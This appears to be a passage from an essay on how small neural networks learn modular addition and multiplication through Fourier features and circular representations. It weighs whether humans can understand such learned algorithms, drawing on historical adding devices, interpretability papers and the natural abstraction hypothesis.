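One-hot inputs also change what addition is. Adding 2 and 3 now means combining a list with its 1 at position 2 and a list with its 1 at position 3 into a list with its 1 at position 5. Mathematicians call this operation convolution. For two lists f and g, the entry of the combined list at position t is

∑ f(s) g(t − s)

where s runs over all positions and t − s wraps round at p. With one-hot lists, every product is zero except the one at t = a + b.

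The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency, and it is essentially the only change of basis that does this for every pair of lists. The multiplication property is equivalent to the fact that shifting a wave only multiplies it by a constant. A mathematician who saw the task as a convolution would probably try the Fourier transform first.

Nanda and Lieberum point out that producing the waves is also easy for the network, even though it looks like the hard part. Going from one-hot lists to waves is only a rotation of the input space.

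One objection is that this argument also seems to predict Fourier features for ordinary addition, since adding one-hot numbers is a convolution too. A network could more simply learn the size of each symbol and add the sizes. The language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied represent numbers with both circles and a line for size, so they partly fit each prediction. But those models learned from text full of decimal numbers, so we can't infer from them what a small network would do with unordered symbols.

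A method also seems more natural once someone has discovered it. The convolution argument entered the discussion months after Nanda and Lieberum published the algorithm. The best answer to this worry is the XOR experiment, in which Wang and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to predict a different set of patterns before training the network.

### A clock with several hands

Nanda and colleagues describe their network as converting addition "to rotation about a circle", and teachers often introduce modular arithmetic the same way. The comparison leaves out that the network uses several frequencies and finishes by scoring every possible answer.

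An ordinary clock uses more than one frequency. Over the 720 minutes in twelve hours, the hour hand goes around once and the minute hand twelve times, so their frequencies are 1 and 12 for the modulus 720. The hour hand moves only half a degree a minute, so hardly anyone could read the exact minute from it. The minute hand moves 6° a minute, but it returns to the same place every hour, so people combine the two. The network also combines circles to resolve the ambiguity each one leaves, although its frequencies are not arranged from coarse to fine.

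The final scoring is less strange than it sounds, because choosing the answer whose angle is closest to the result is much like reading the mark nearest to a clock's hand. The comparison is weaker for the addition step, since a clock hand turns without multiplying coordinates or averaging two points. If most transformers rely on midpoints, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded, the clock illustrates how they represent numbers well but doesn't illustrate well how they add them.

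### Adding machines that people have built

People have built several devices that add by rotation, by midpoints or with Fourier transforms. The Confederate army in the American Civil War used brass cipher discs with one alphabet inside another. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, turning the inner disc to a key letter adds that letter's number to the number of every letter in the message, modulo 26. This is rotation at frequency 1. The user turns the disc instead of multiplying anything. One circle is enough because the letters are almost 14° apart, which makes them easy to distinguish.

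Nomograms, the printed charts that engineers used for calculation before electronic computers, are closer to the Pizza. The French engineer Maurice d'Ocagne developed their theory in the late nineteenth century. In the simplest kind, the user lays a ruler from a on one vertical scale to b on another. The ruler crosses a third scale, halfway between them, at height (a + b)/2, and the label printed there is a + b. The labels do the doubling that neurons do in the Pizza. But the scales are straight, so the sum doesn't wrap around as it does in modular addition.

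Another version uses a round dial. To add 10 and 5, one draws a line through those hours and then a parallel line through the 12. The second line meets the dial again at the 3. This works because the direction of a line through two hours depends only on their sum. The method also handles 10 + 4, whose midpoint is the centre of the dial, because the line through 10 and 4 still has a direction. Mathematicians use this construction to introduce elliptic curves, where a related rule adds points with straight lines.

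Computer scientists have used the Fourier transform for arithmetic for decades. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a fast way to multiply very large numbers. Their method transforms the digits, multiplies the results frequency by frequency and transforms back. The digits of 100 and 1,000 are one-hot lists, and their product, 100,000, has its 1 at position 2 + 3. On numbers like these, the method adds positions using waves, but with every frequency rather than the few that the neural networks use.

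The closest precedent is Thomas Draper's 2000 adder for quantum computers. To add modulo 16, it represents the first number by its angles on four dials, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 positions, then turns each dial by the second number's angle on that dial.

| Dial | 10 | 5 | Total | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 4 positions | 180° | 90° | 270° | 270° |
| 8 positions | 90° | 225° | 315° | 315° |
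| 16 positions | 225° | 112.5° | 337.5° | 337.5° |

An inverse Fourier transform then converts the angles back into 15. Draper's method needs no extra storage for carried digits, and quantum hardware can turn angles directly. The number of dials, like the number of key frequencies in trained networks, grows with the logarithm of the modulus. The main differences from the networks are that Draper chose the dials systematically and his circuit does not score every candidate answer. Nanda told Quanta Magazine that the network's method makes sense "if you're built out of linear algebra", and Draper's choice illustrates this point because the available parts make waves a sensible choice in both cases.

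Machine-learning engineers also build waves into their models. In 2017 the designers of the transformer marked each word's position with sines and cosines of many frequencies, partly because moving a fixed number of places is then a simple linear operation. Analysts often store the hour of the day as a cosine and a sine so that 23:00 is close to midnight. More recently, *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani) added a penalty that favours a small number of waves in the input and output weights, and trained networks up to three times faster. The 2017 design is independent evidence of what people would design because it came before anyone had dissected a modular-addition network, whereas the idea for the penalty came from networks that had already learned to use waves.

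Gromov wrote the weights of an adding network by hand. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* combines networks of this kind, some that add and some that multiply, and sharpens each intermediate result into a nearly one-hot vector before passing it to the next network. If the component networks are wide enough, the combined network can compute any polynomial in two numbers, including polynomials that standard networks fail to learn from examples.

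People have repeatedly chosen rotation, midpoints or Fourier transforms when these suited their materials, so it is wrong to say in general that no person would design this, even though nobody adds hours this way in daily life. No precedent matches details such as the arbitrary set of frequencies or the dozens of ReLU neurons that together double an angle, and a human designer would probably have made both tidier.

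### Whether one competent reader is enough

If people could design the method but rarely use it, its interpretability might depend only on whether someone can follow it. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Sines, cosines and frequencies easily meet this standard.

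The standard has a weakness as a test of interpretability, because no successful explanation could fail it. Freiesleben notes that human concepts keep changing, and that "smartphone" was not one a century ago. An alien-looking concept therefore becomes human as soon as one researcher learns to use and explain it.

The best reply is that most uses of an explanation require only one competent reader. For example, someone who wants to know whether a Pizza network will make mistakes on nearly opposite numbers needs an argument that an expert can check, even if most people wouldn't find it natural. Familiarity can even do harm, because people can easily accept a familiar step, such as the Clock's multiplication, without testing it.

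Freiesleben also requires more than a recognisable concept, holding that a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of that concept and if removing or changing it affects the concept's role in the prediction. The key frequencies in the modulus-113 network pass this test, because deleting them ruins the answers. Freiesleben thinks networks in general probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

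Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter condition for the explanation as a whole. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts also match the network's at each layer. The Clock is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to Model B, because Model B's neurons receive midpoints, so a reader can understand the Clock fully and still be wrong about how Model B works.

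Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without the principle, but that is not evidence that the principle is true. Modular addition is one of the better examples in its favour, although even there the explanations are incomplete.

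### Multiplication through the wrong transform

A sceptic could reply that only readers who know the right mathematics can understand these networks. Modular multiplication shows how much that knowledge can matter. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. For addition, they found the usual few frequencies. For multiplication, the network used all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines. They concluded that multiplication requires every frequency, which would make its procedure much less tidy than the one for addition.

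Their transform ran over the numbers in their usual order, but multiplication is addition of exponents, as Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. A number's exponent in such a list is its discrete logarithm.

The simplest wave over the exponents alternates between 1 and −1. In the usual order of the numbers from 1 to 6, its values are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, which looks irregular. With a 0 added for the number 0, the ordinary Fourier transform gives all three possible frequencies exactly equal strength. By a classical result in number theory, for any prime modulus, a wave over the exponents, taken as a cosine and sine pair, contains every ordinary frequency equally, so the ordinary transform is the wrong one for it and shows a flat spectrum even though the wave is clean.

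The same reasoning may explain the bias toward cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw. A wave over the exponents that makes an even number of turns has the same value at a and at p − a, so its ordinary Fourier transform contains only cosines. The bias would follow if their networks used mostly even frequencies, but they did not measure this.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* applied both transforms to one transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. The transformer had the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues' addition network. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how concentrated the spectrum is, from 0 when all frequencies are equally strong to 1 when a single frequency dominates.

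| Measure | Waves over the numbers | Waves over the exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both columns describe the same weights. The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56, three of which are even. Networks for ten prime moduli from 59 to 113 had four to seven key frequencies, and at modulus 113 the pattern appeared for about 80% of random starts. The evidence is spectra and neuron patterns, and no test deleted the key frequencies. As in the early work on addition, this evidence shows which waves the network contains more clearly than how the network combines them.

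The right transform predates 2026. In 2024, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reordered the weights of a trained multiplication network by exponent and found that they were periodic. That network had a single layer of 500 neurons and no attention. *The Discrete-Log Clock* incorrectly lists this work among those that used the ordinary transform. The mathematics was already available, but someone had to think of applying it to a transformer's weights.

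Discrete logarithms work only when every number in the table has an inverse, meaning that multiplying by it can be undone. On a 12-hour dial, multiplying 1, 4, 7 or 10 by 4 gives 4, so multiplying by 4 cannot be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the Fourier account to multiplication without inverses by treating different regions of the numbers separately.

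The need for special knowledge is a fairly weak objection, since most technical explanations have prerequisites and the mathematics in this case was standard. *The Discrete-Log Clock* recommends choosing the Fourier transform that fits the algebra of the task, but this requires knowing that algebra, and nobody knows it for most of what a language model does. A network that looks disordered could therefore have no simple structure, or it could have one that nobody has thought to look for.

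### Reading the networks that happen to be readable

Liu told Quanta Magazine that in the readable cases the network "just happens" to find something that humans can interpret. On this view, researchers have learned about the networks they can read, and it is chance how many networks in a sample are readable. About a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks passed their circle test, a result consistent with this view.

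Researchers also selected the task. In his review, Nanda says that he partly stumbled on a problem where interpretation was unusually easy, because the model was small and the task was clean. He thinks people overrate the work and take too much interest in the particular algorithm, and that the work's main value was to prove that such reverse engineering is possible. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what neural networks do.

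Selecting readable networks to study affects claims about how common such networks are more than it affects the account of any one network. Even for the general claim, "just happens" understates the evidence, because theory gives reasons to expect waves in simple networks, and a network that fails a strict circle test can still be readable. Multiplication networks looked disordered at first and later looked orderly, though the networks themselves hadn't changed. Some of the remaining cases may also become readable, but this one success doesn't establish that they will.

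The survey by Furuta and colleagues is a better sample of tasks, because they chose a range of operations without knowing which would be readable. Networks that generalised on polynomials often combined the patterns found for addition and multiplication. On harder polynomials, which cannot be factorised in a suitable way, the networks showed no clear pattern and often failed to generalise. In this sample, readable structure and generalisation tended to occur together, as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism would predict.

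*Grokking Modular Polynomials* offers a possible reason. It conjectures that ordinary networks generalise on a modular task when the task has the form

h(g₁(a) + g₂(b))

where g₁, g₂ and h are functions that relabel the numbers. The network would relabel each input, add on a dial and relabel the result. Multiplication fits this form once zero is set aside, with discrete logarithms as the relabelling. So does a² + b², but a³ + ab does not. The experiments showed a clear difference in performance between tasks that fit and tasks that don't, but there is no proof.

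If the conjecture is right, most of the modular arithmetic tasks that small networks can learn reduce to addition, and researchers know how to read the algorithm for addition. That would explain why the algorithms learned for modular arithmetic are readable. It would also make modular arithmetic a poor guide to tasks that don't reduce to addition.

### A catalogue of directions

Popular interpretability tools might miss an algorithm like this even if people could understand it. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which represent each internal state of a network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The researchers then try to name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

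*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions two assumptions behind this approach: that networks represent nearly everything as directions, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. The essay accepts that networks represent many things as directions. Its example is the counter in a program's loop, which has a simple job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so one has to know the program to understand it.

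The neurons in a Pizza network present the same difficulty. Each one supplies a single rectangle of the integral that Yip and colleagues described, so it makes sense only as part of the sum. The pairs of numbers that activate a neuron have midpoints that lie in a certain direction on one circle, but it would be hard to name that pattern from a list of the pairs without already knowing about the circle and the integral.

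A dictionary with enough entries could also have one for each of the 113 numbers. Each entry would be easy to label, but the labels wouldn't explain how the network adds. The essay describes a similar danger with Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system.

The best defense of these tools is that the weaker assumption has held up well, as the essay itself says. A circle occupies only two directions, so researchers could extend their methods to look for pairs of directions and the shapes that data form in them. Feucht and colleagues found Llama's circles by searching for waves in its internal values, though they had a good idea of what to look for and could put the numbers in order before they began. The objection therefore concerns how researchers search for an algorithm, and a better search could answer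 it. It doesn't show that people would fail to understand the algorithm once they found it.

### Whether different learners reach the same ideas

These disputes are part of a wider uncertainty about whether the variables researchers name belong to the network or only to their description of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

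John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of learners, including people and neural networks, will converge on the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps only what matters for predicting the rest of the world. For example, an engineer can summarise a gear in a machine by its angle of rotation and ignore the positions of its atoms. If the hypothesis is right, people should often recognise what they find inside a network.

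Modular addition seems to support this hypothesis. Networks with different designs and random starting weights arrange numbers in circles, and mathematicians had used the same waves long before. But networks use different frequencies and combine their circles in more than one way, which fits a loose version of the hypothesis, with a small set of useful summaries for each subject, better than a strict version with exactly one natural summary. People also use different summaries. In the month experiment, the English speakers recited a list and the bilinguals used arithmetic to solve the same problem.

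The support is limited because the task nearly forces mathematicians and networks to agree. Only waves turn every shift into multiplication by a constant, so a learner that has to handle shifts with weighted sums has few alternatives. Mathematicians and networks could therefore agree here without any general tendency to represent the world alike. No comparable theorem determines how a learner must represent a tree or a human value, the kinds of concepts the hypothesis is mainly about. Modular addition also has no noise and very little irrelevant detail, so it is a poor test of a hypothesis about what learners discard.

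If networks had generalised perfectly on such a simple task with variables that no mathematician could make sense of, that would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis, and more informative than success in interpreting them. The networks that researchers have not yet deciphered are not such evidence, because the multiplication case shows that a structure can be simple and still go unrecognised.

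Llama is more relevant in one way, since it learned from text about the world rather than from a single table. Its decimal periods resemble human digits, but it probably picked them up from human writing rather than arriving at them independently. Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend on experience. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but he expects them to recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they encounter it. The equivalent test would be to train a network on a task whose mathematics nobody knows in advance, and see whether people can recognise and use the network's variables once they see them.
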